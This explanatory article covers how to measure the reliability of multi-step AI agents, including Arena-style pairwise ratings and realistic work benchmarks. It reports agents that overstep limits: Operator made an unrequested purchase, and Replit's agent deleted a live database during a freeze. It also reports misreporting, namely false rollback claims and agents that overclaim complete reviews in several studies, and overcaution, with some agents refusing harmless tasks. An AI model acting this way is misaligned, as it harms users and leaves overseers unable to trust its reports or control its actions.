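# How to measure the reliability of multi-step AI agents on realistic work tasks

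## What is a multi-step AI agent, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, opening files, querying a database or filling in a form. It works through a job in many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People now ask agents to rebook trains, process refunds, match invoices and repair software, but worry about whether they can depend on the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people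 by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

### A folder of receipts

Suppose an office manager gives an agent forty receipts from a sales trip and a spreadsheet in which the travellers typed their expenses. She asks it to match every receipt to a line, correct wrong amounts, flag any line without a receipt, and tell her what it did.

An **agent** is a language model together with its **harness**, the software around the model. The model can only produce text, so the harness gives it instructions, memory and a list of tools, and runs the loop in which its commands are carried out. The model first reads the manager's request, then writes a command in an agreed format to open the first receipt. The harness carries out the command and adds the contents of the receipt to the model's input. The model's next command looks up the hotel's name in the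 spreadsheet. The receipt shows 412.60 and the spreadsheet 421.60, so a third command changes the cell. After perhaps a hundred such steps, the model writes a message to the manager instead of a command, and the harness ends the loop.

The **environment** is the files and anything else the tools can reach, including the manager's mailbox if the harness gives access to it. A **run** is one attempt at the job, from the request to the end of the work. Its **trajectory** is the full record of every message, command and result, in order. The corrected spreadsheet is the **deliverable**. The **grader** decides whether the run succeeded, and may be a program that compares the spreadsheet with a correct copy, a second language model, or an accountant. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript", and many engineers call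 the harness a "scaffold".

The same guide points out that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together, even if a headline credits the score to the model alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) go further in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, arguing that a change of prompt, tool or model can invalidate the evidence from the earlier set-up, so somebody has to retest whatever the change affects. An office manager who installs an update therefore can't assume that the earlier results still apply.

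The example resembles work that researchers have given to real agents. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to enter 50 hotel receipts into Microsoft's finance software. Each receipt needed between 4 and 23 expense lines, and the agent had to allocate the full amount. Most failures came from mundane details, such as two charges on one receipt that were both named "Hotel Tax" but had different amounts, or an item whose name matched none of the software's 23 categories.

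### Actions, errors and reports

Testing a chatbot is fairly simple because a grader only has to mark its reply to a prompt. If the reply is bad, the user can ignore it, and nothing else has changed. An agent can also change things outside the conversation, and those changes remain even if the user ignores its reply.

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could get delivered. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, he logged in to grocery services that held his credit card details so that Operator could search them. While he was away from his computer, Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the bill to about $31. Fowler had asked only for a search, and OpenAI's rules require Operator to get the user's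 confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI conceded that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68.

A far more destructive case followed in July. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent still wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then falsely told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. SaaStr's account adds that he had given eleven warnings in capital letters and that the agent had direct access to the live database during development. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones.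 This fix changes the environment rather than the model, which is sensible because a model cannot delete data its tools cannot reach. Much of the coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other text, and it is poor evidence of the cause.

Neither case shows how often such failures happen, and Pan and colleagues warn against estimating a rate from incidents when nobody has recorded how much the agents were used. The two cases do show that a grader has to check for changes nobody requested as well as for the requested change.

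Even a permitted action can leave its result in doubt. For example, the agent with the receipts might post a correction to the company ledger and get back an unclear status message. If the correction went through, posting it again may enter it twice. If it did not, moving on leaves the ledger wrong. The agent should therefore check the ledger before doing either. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in twelve tasks with fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. The unclear operation had taken effect in half of the runs and had not in the other half. The agents completed 67 of 180 runs in the first case, close to the 70 of 180 they completed under ordinary conditions, but only 14 of 180 in the second. We would expect this pattern if they mostly carried on as though the operation had worked. The run records support that explanation, since 235 of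 the 310 runs in which the unclear message appeared contained neither a successful check of the relevant state nor a successful retry. Several of these models were also weak on the ordinary tasks, so the figures may not reflect how well leading agents perform, though they face the same problem.

Errors also carry forward. In Fowler's other test, Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan and reported one at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan was actually $13 a month less than his current bill. Fowler noticed and asked for the full price, which Operator then gave correctly. If the next step had been to switch plans, Operator would have based that decision on the wrong figure. In bookkeeping, each month starts from the previous month's balances, so mistakes can accumulate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports on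 AccountingBench, a 2025 test by a software vendor that used a year of a real company's financial data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants. Later they were off by more than 15%, about half a million dollars. Those models are now old, and a current one would probably stay accurate for longer.

Users can't always trust an agent's final message. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent announces that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review folders of files, including a set of mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. They then checked in the trajectories which files the agents had read,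 counting a file as read if a single distinctive line of it had appeared. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file wholly unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs where it read something from every file. Agents that reported only partial coverage missed even more, 76.8%, but the reader at least knew that the review was unfinished. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios demanding because simpler folders did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they caution against applying the percentages to agents' work in general.

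Evidence from ordinary use is milder but still concerning. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Unsupported claims may still be true, so this figure is not the rate of false claims. They also studied claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Most of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to execute, which the user discovered on restarting the server. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, paraphrases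 a user who discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. The harm can continue after the conversation ends, because a second agent that picks up the work will start from the first one's report.

### Capability and reliability

An average score over many runs doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently on the same tasks or unpredictably on any task, even when the grader is always right. Suppose an employer has 100 folders of receipts to process each month, 20 of which contain foreign currency. A steady agent fails on those 20 every month and handles the rest correctly. An erratic agent has a one-in-five chance of failing on any folder, whatever it contains. Both agents have an average success rate of 80%.

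The employer can plan around the steady agent. After a few weeks she sees the pattern, sends the 20 foreign folders to a bookkeeper and lets the other 80 through. With the erratic agent she expects about 20 bad folders a month but can't tell which they will be, so somebody must check all 100. That may take most of the time the agent was meant to save. She also can't infer much about February from a good result in January. If the same kind of folder comes in every month, the chance that the erratic agent gets it right twelve times in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

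**Capability** is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and by that measure the erratic agent is better because it can complete any folder. **Reliability** is how far users can count on an agent's success across repeats and changed conditions, and how far its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. The erratic agent can still be the right choice when there is an easy, accurate check, because the employer can rerun the 20 folders that fail it and, if the attempts are independent, expect about 16 to come out right. Rerunning the steady agent won't fix its errors with exchange rates. But much office work has no such check, and rerunning is risky when the first attempt has already altered the ledger. The steady agent's advantage also depends on its failures sharing some feature that the employer can recognise beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between two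 models of equal accuracy, and specify that the failing tasks be "identifiable".

Better models could eventually make the distinction between capability and reliability unimportant, since an agent that never fails is reliable by definition. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. In support of the first claim, they found that accuracy rose steadily across 15 models released over two years, while reliability improved only slightly. The second claim matters little to the employer, whose receipts are not getting harder. For a fixed and fairly easy job, greater capability may well bring reliability with it.

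How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant with that review but unacceptable without it. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions under which the agent will work, and evidence from those conditions. For the receipts, the conditions might be folders of up to forty receipts in English, and a failure might be any wrong amount or any unrequested change to the spreadsheet.

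### Four aspects of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making treat reliability, and settled on four aspects, which they measure with twelve metrics. *Consistency* means the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. *Robustness* means it keeps working when those conditions change, as when a user rewords the request or a tool times out. *Predictability* means users can judge from the agent's stated confidence which results to accept and which to check. *Limited harm*, which they call safety in a deliberately narrow sense, means the agent's failures do little damage.

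An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. The steady agent in the receipts example is perfectly consistent, but a fifth of its work is wrong. Replit's agent failed mainly on harm, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a robustness test that worded the ban on deletion in different ways might also have exposed the weakness. For Operator, they point to a test of whether it asks before it pays. They think such tests could have caught both faults before release, which is plausible, but they are judging in hindsight and tested neither product. They also imagine two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misfiles a document, which takes a few seconds to correct, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

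## Why does voting between two chatbot answers say little about an agent?

The best-known public ranking of language models measures which of two answers people prefer, which is simpler than reliability. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and two other universities launched the ranking in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor to the website types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. AI companies cite their Arena results widely, and an office manager choosing an agent for her receipts might well look there first.

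The founders used **pairwise comparison** because a large crowd can pick the better of two answers much more easily than it can apply one marking scheme consistently (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its rating R. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

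P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

A program finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. Ratings of 1200, 1100 and 1000 fit these votes and imply that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly. This prediction can fail if C is good at the things A does badly. Ratings of 1700, 1600 and 1500 would fit the votes just as well, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings and the level of the scale is a convention.

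Arena's text leaderboard has listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500 and Mistral Small, a small model from January 2025, at 1274. By the formula, Claude Fable 5 would win 51% of votes against Muse Spark and 79% against Mistral Small. Votes can't reliably separate models only a few points apart, so Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each model could hold within the margins of error.

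### The missing success rate

If people voted on agents perfectly, each voter would know whether each agent finished the job, vote for the one that did, and toss a coin if both or neither did. If agent A finishes 98% of jobs, agent B finishes 70%, and their failures are unrelated, then in 100 jobs we expect A alone to finish 29.4 and B alone to finish 1.4. Coin tosses decide the other 69.2, and A wins half of those. That gives A 64 votes and a lead of 100 Elo points.

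Now take agents C and D, which finish 30% and 2% of jobs. Out of 100 jobs, we expect C alone to finish 29.4 and D alone to finish 1.4, with a coin toss again deciding the other 69.2. C therefore wins 64 votes and leads D by 100 points, the same lead A has over B. But nearly all the coin tosses between A and B follow two successes, while nearly all those between C and D follow two failures. An employer might check A's work only lightly, but she should not give the job to C at all.

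With such voters, an agent's expected share of the votes is 50% plus half of the difference you get by subtracting its opponent's success rate from its own. The steady and erratic agents in the receipts example both succeed 80% of the time, so they would split the votes evenly and receive the same rating. Each vote compares one run of each agent, so voters never see the repeated runs that would distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one.

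The share of "both are bad" votes is not a reliable failure rate, because it can rise even when the models stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

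The rise also appeared among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked using an identifier derived from their network address. This suggests that individual people became harder to please, and that the rise didn't come only from harsher new voters. Harder requests may also explain part of it, because the vote log contains no prompts and the researchers could control for difficulty only through tags and similar measures. Either way, the share is a poor measure of how often models fail. Across all votes it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the researchers estimate that a typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the start.

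### What a voter can check

Even with chatbots, voters don't always know which answer is right. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 Arena comparisons without knowing which model was which, using a search engine to check facts. Each comparison took three to five minutes on average. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap between these rates to the original voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

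That is respectable agreement for volunteers, but the answers were short. In Arena's early data they averaged 269 tokens, the word fragments that models process, or about 200 words. The office manager's job produces a spreadsheet based on forty receipts. At one minute per receipt, she would need 80 minutes to check the work of two agents, and few people will spend that long on a vote. Voters are more likely to read only the agents' closing messages. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often say they reviewed everything when they did not, so the more reassuring message may come from the worse agent. Voters also can't tell from the messages whether an update to a ledger or database went through.

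### Length, looks and position

Presentation influences votes too. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where users submit a dataset and a question, and two anonymous agents each produce a complete analysis. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on these analyses. Reports with more figures and tables and reports from longer runs were more likely to win, even after the researchers controlled for which models were competing. Users most often gave completeness as their reason.

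Some of this is reasonable, because an extra chart can make an analysis more useful and an agent that runs longer may have done more of the work. But a chart can also plot the wrong numbers, and the vote count doesn't distinguish a useful chart from a wrong one.

Arena corrects for some influences of this kind. According to its *FAQ*, the Bradley-Terry model is easy to extend with other features of the answers. For example, an analyst can add a term for the difference in length, and the program then estimates how many votes extra length tends to win and keeps that effect out of the ratings. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two such corrections for comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.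 In July, Arena launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

These corrections can adjust only for things that somebody can measure in the answer, so they can't account for a failed database update that neither the voter nor the analyst saw.

### Selective testing

Labs can also affect which results reach the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena votes and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

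A lab can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Every rating includes some luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose 27 identical models have a true rating of 1200, and luck gives their measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will average about 1220. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

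Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it. It estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected that the much larger gains in the paper's simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores varied. Arena is right that this choice determines the size of the simulated gain. But the overlapping margins do not refute the criticism, because a lab that picks its highest score benefits from differences that fall within the margin of error.

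The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of test prompts drawn from Arena. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model instead of human votes to judge answers, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the live site.

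Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several private versions of a model and withdraw unreleased ones. Arena now marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private score.

For an employer choosing an agent, this dispute matters less than it may seem. A gain of 11 points raises a chatbot's share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. Removing that gain would make the ranking fairer, but the employer would still not know how many jobs an agent finishes.

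### Votes on agents at work

Some newer arenas let people watch agents work. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user sets up a cloud computer with files, websites and applications, and writes a task, such as sending a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical copies of that computer. The user watches recordings of both, votes for one or declares a tie, and marks whether each agent completed the task correctly. The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, covering 12 agents, after removing invalid submissions and very weak agents. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants.

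The correctness marks show whether an agent was correct, which a rating does not. The table shows eight of the agents. The ratings and correctness rates come from Wang and colleagues, and the expected vote shares follow from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Agent | Rating | Expected share of votes against Claude Sonnet 4 | Tasks that users marked correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | – | 52.0% |
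| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 46% | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 39% | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 36% | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 33% | 41.8% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 17% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 13% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 13% | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 would win about seven in eight votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet users judged that it got only about half its tasks right. That success rate can't be calculated from a rating of 1167. Current agents are much stronger than these older ones, but even if every agent in the table improved, their ratings still wouldn't show how often they succeed.

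The arena's ranking differed from those of established tests. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, had set a record of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which programs check whether agents have completed set computer tasks. In the arena it came fifth, though on only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that it often chose the wrong tool for everyday tasks and made errors that did not show up in the recordings. They also split 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and the agents ranked differently in the two groups. The differences between the arena and the established tests therefore don't show that voters and programs would disagree about the same piece of work.

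Correctness had the strongest influence on users' votes. When both agents had succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. In a closer study of 100 cases, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Such a vote makes sense for a user who plans to finish the job herself, but it raises the agent's rating as much as a vote for a finished job.

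*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller comparison of five models that carried out users' tasks on the live web. Users saw each agent's output and an animation of its steps. The researchers ignored "both are bad" votes because they wanted to measure partial progress, so the ranking did not account for when both agents failed. DeepSeek R1 came first, although it was the only model that could not process screenshots.

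In a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, R1 never detected the privacy banner that covered part of the page, but it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Some of those tasks may have been complete, since an agent that reads the page's underlying text might not need to close a banner to list the headlines. The ranking is weak evidence in any case, because the 109 votes covered ten possible pairs of models, or about 11 votes a pair.

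Anupam and colleagues also asked new participants to judge 25 of the comparisons again. These participants spent an average of 57 seconds on each, less than a third of the time that the Berkeley students needed for a pair of chatbot answers. The majority of the new participants agreed with the original user in 63.2% of cases, and in all of them once the researchers removed ties. So people mostly agreed on which agent did better, but not on whether the difference was large enough to matter.

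### Preference and accuracy

The most favourable evidence for pairwise comparison comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026). The study used five sets of questions with known answers: school mathematics, graduate-level science, short factual questions, difficult questions from many subjects, and a mixture of reasoning puzzles. On each set, it ranked between 10 and 27 models twice, once by accuracy and once by Bradley-Terry ratings from comparisons judged by a language model that did not have the correct answers.

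Remeli and Hardt report that the rankings agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. On four of the five sets, only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in a different order. The figure was 20% for the short factual questions, of which the judge itself could answer only 4.9% correctly. Even a weak judge can be better at comparing answers than at marking them. When the same judge instead marked each answer as right or wrong, 38.2% of the pairs came out in the wrong order.

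This is surprising, because in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on grounds other than correctness. Some of those grounds were still related to a model's accuracy. For instance, models that kept repeating themselves after their final answer tended to be less accurate, and the judge tended to choose answers without the repetition. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own family of models changed the rankings only slightly.

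But these questions differ from an agent's work because each has a known correct answer and the judge sees everything the model produced. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result holds for open-ended tasks, and did not test models trained specifically to win comparisons.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give a success rate. Three agents that finish 95%, 80% and 60% of their jobs rank in the same order as three that finish 12%, 7% and 3%. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their method "does not detect collective incompetence". Within each set of questions, though, the ratings rose roughly linearly with accuracy, so an evaluator could use them to estimate some agents' success rates after grading a few others directly.

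### Where pairwise comparison works

Pairwise voting works well when the evaluator wants to know people's preferences. If an agent writes letters or designs slides, the reader's view of the tone or layout is part of the result, and a program has no correct answer to check against. Voting also works for choosing between two versions of an agent when somebody has already established that the current version does the job well enough. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that such relative verdicts stay fairly stable even as people's standards rise. The researchers recommend keeping some unchanged models in the comparison as fixed reference points.

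An employer learns more from a comparison if one of the two deliverables comes from a human professional, as in OpenAI's GDPval, because she can then judge the agent's work against a familiar standard. Arenas can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. Users' comments on individual steps led Anupam and colleagues to study how agents handle pop-up banners and CAPTCHAs. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking for agents that draws on records of their sessions rather than preference votes alone.

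In the receipts example, the office manager could reasonably let the travellers vote on which agent writes the clearer summary of their expenses, as long as somebody has first checked both spreadsheets against the receipts.

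## How are realistic work tasks built for testing agents?

To measure how often an agent finishes a job, an evaluator has to provide the job and the files, accounts and people it involves. Early tests of language models were sets of questions, so they needed none of these. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions from academic exams. Three **benchmarks**, or standard tests, from 2023 added tools and environments. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and a program runs the project's tests on its fix. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites. GAIA still consists of questions, but a model has to search the web or read files to answer them. SWE-bench is now poor at ranking the best agents. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of adjacent agents in the top ten on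 SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, differ by less than the errors in its tests. None of the three benchmarks is among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index of model performance, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Newer benchmarks resemble everyday work more closely. They simulate a workplace, recreate requests from real people, run agents on live websites, or use finished projects collected from professionals.

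### A simulated shop

Yao, Shinn and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to test agents on customer service at two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. Each business has a database, which the agent can read and change only through its tools, and a policy document with rules such as which orders the agent may cancel. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two businesses have 165 tasks and 28 tools in total.

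Suppose the brief describes a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, but mentions the thermostat only after the agent has dealt with the keyboard. If the policy allows one exchange per order, an agent that exchanges the keyboard straight away can no longer exchange the thermostat. Before changing the order, a careful agent asks whether she wants to exchange anything else. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

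The evaluator can then restore the database and run the task again from the same starting point. Only the customer's messages vary, because the model playing her may word things differently or mention the thermostat earlier.

Newer benchmarks still use τ-bench's design, although Artificial Analysis now counts two of τ-bench's successors among its legacy tests. Li and colleagues applied the design to office work, with simulated copies of Slack and four Google services, including Gmail and Calendar. They recorded requests and responses from real accounts and checked whether the copies behaved the same way, which exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug. Any of these could have made an agent fail or succeed for a reason that does not exist in the real product.

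Even an accurate simulation of a workplace contains only the complications its builders thought of. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software firm, adds obstructive pop-ups and colleagues played by language models, but its builders had to think of these too.

### Requests from real users

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on records of what people had asked an agent to do. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and its users were employees of the organisation that operated it. They asked it to inspect code, edit files, run commands and extract data as part of their ordinary work.

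A recorded session can't be used directly as a test because the files have since changed and the request may refer to something the user said earlier. For each session they selected, the researchers rebuilt the folder as it was at the start, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. The rewritten request could not contain hints about the solution. If a task depended on a private service, they replaced the service with a stand-in or dropped the task.

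They filtered 76,155 sessions in which the agent had used tools down to 281 tasks. Such heavy filtering could easily leave an unrepresentative sample, so they compared the final tasks with the original sessions by type of task, number of user messages, number of tools available and number of tool calls. All four differences were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

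That comparison can't show whether the tasks are as vague or messy as the originals. They probably aren't, because the rewriting clears up references that the original user left unexplained. The researchers also removed tasks that required subjective judgement, and they acknowledge that the filtering tends to lose tasks that need passwords, files that can't be released or graphical programs.

The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 65.8% of the tasks. Lv and colleagues got 34 more tasks by applying the same procedure to 11,638 later sessions, so they can update the benchmark as these employees' requests change. The benchmark is less informative about other people's requests, such as those in *ShellBench* (2026), which draws on a different mix from people's personal lives.

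### Live websites

A rebuilt folder can't reproduce a website that changes its layout, requires a login or has defenses against bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from CLAWSBENCH, tested agents on 153 tasks across 144 real websites. The tasks included making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

A successful run on a real website would place a real order. To prevent this, a person first completes each task in a browser that records its traffic, and notes which request to the website's server would commit the order. During the agent's run, software blocks the matching request before it reaches the server and saves its contents, such as the items and the delivery address. Everything before that request happens on the real site. A model judge then compares the saved contents and the agent's trajectory with the person's.

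The software stopped the right request in all 153 human runs and never interfered with ordinary browsing. These runs are weaker evidence about agents, which may take routes that no person took, so Zhang and colleagues promise safety only for the requests they identified. They left out tasks with several irreversible steps, tasks behind mandatory phone codes or identity checks, and payments that they couldn't safely intercept. The benchmark therefore misses some of the jobs in which a mistake would do the most harm. The agent also never gets the site's reply to its order, so the test doesn't show how it would respond if the bank declined the card.

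Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks, the most of eight models, while GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. Both models reportedly scored far higher on WebArena. Some failures had little to do with the agents' ability to do the task. Websites blocked agents as suspected bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped just before the final step. A user would count all of these as failures. But every run began with a fresh browser profile, and a site may be more likely to block a browser with no history than the user's own.

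These models are no longer the strongest, and ClawBench has since added 130 tasks on 63 platforms. Its leaderboard reports separately how often an agent reaches the final request and how often the contents of that request are correct.

### Projects from professionals

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, has the broadest collection of tasks. More than 250 experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks. For each project, the expert supplied a description, the input files, the software to use, the expected deliverable and a way to grade it. Reviewers sent weak proposals back for revision. Engineers turned the accepted ones into tasks on a virtual computer and tried them out. Other experts checked that the reference answer was correct and that the grading was neither impossibly strict nor too lenient.

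A project had to be a whole piece of work. Moving a running cheetah into the video of another race qualified because it involved tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small to qualify.

The 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields in 13 groups, and 323 of them still need final checks. The researchers derived these categories from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital. Only 150 of the tasks are public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

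In the first results, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did best and fully completed about one task in four. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports 26.2%, from an early version of the paper, and a later version reports 24.0%. In that later version, no agent fully completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Berkeley RDI, a centre that co-leads the project, reported in its newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.6% on 152 tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes the latest leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. The leaderboard does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

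The leaderboard uses a revised set of 122 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.3% on the revised set, almost the same as in July, though with a different effort setting, so most of the rise probably comes from better agents rather than easier tasks.

With the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.5 completed 65.0% of the tasks that Lv and colleagues rebuilt from employees' sessions, but 21.1% of those in Agents' Last Exam. Both sets come from real work, so realism alone doesn't make a task hard. The time limit per run was ten minutes for the rebuilt tasks and five hours for the experts' projects in Agents' Last Exam. An employer would need to know which set her office's tasks resemble before using either score to predict how GPT-5.5 would do there.

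### The price of realism

Suppose an evaluator wants to turn the office manager's folder of receipts into a test. The simplest version has forty legible receipts, one spreadsheet and complete instructions. The evaluator can make it more realistic in several ways, but each has a drawback.

Real requests are often vague. A manager might write only "sort out the expenses from the Lyon trip", which leaves open whether the agent should correct wrong amounts or just flag them. If either is acceptable, the grader can't compare the agent's spreadsheet with a single correct copy. A language model could play the manager and answer the agent's questions, as in τ-bench, but its answers would vary from run to run. Alternatively, the request could be spelled out, which makes grading easier, but the task would no longer test whether the agent asks what the manager wants.

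Real folders are cluttered too. The manager's might hold last year's receipts and three versions of the spreadsheet. *ShellBench* describes a benchmark called Workspace-Bench, which has 388 tasks set in large collections of professional files, some with several historical versions. Clutter barely affects repeatability, because a program can restore the same files before every run. But someone has to check that the clutter doesn't contain a second defensible answer.

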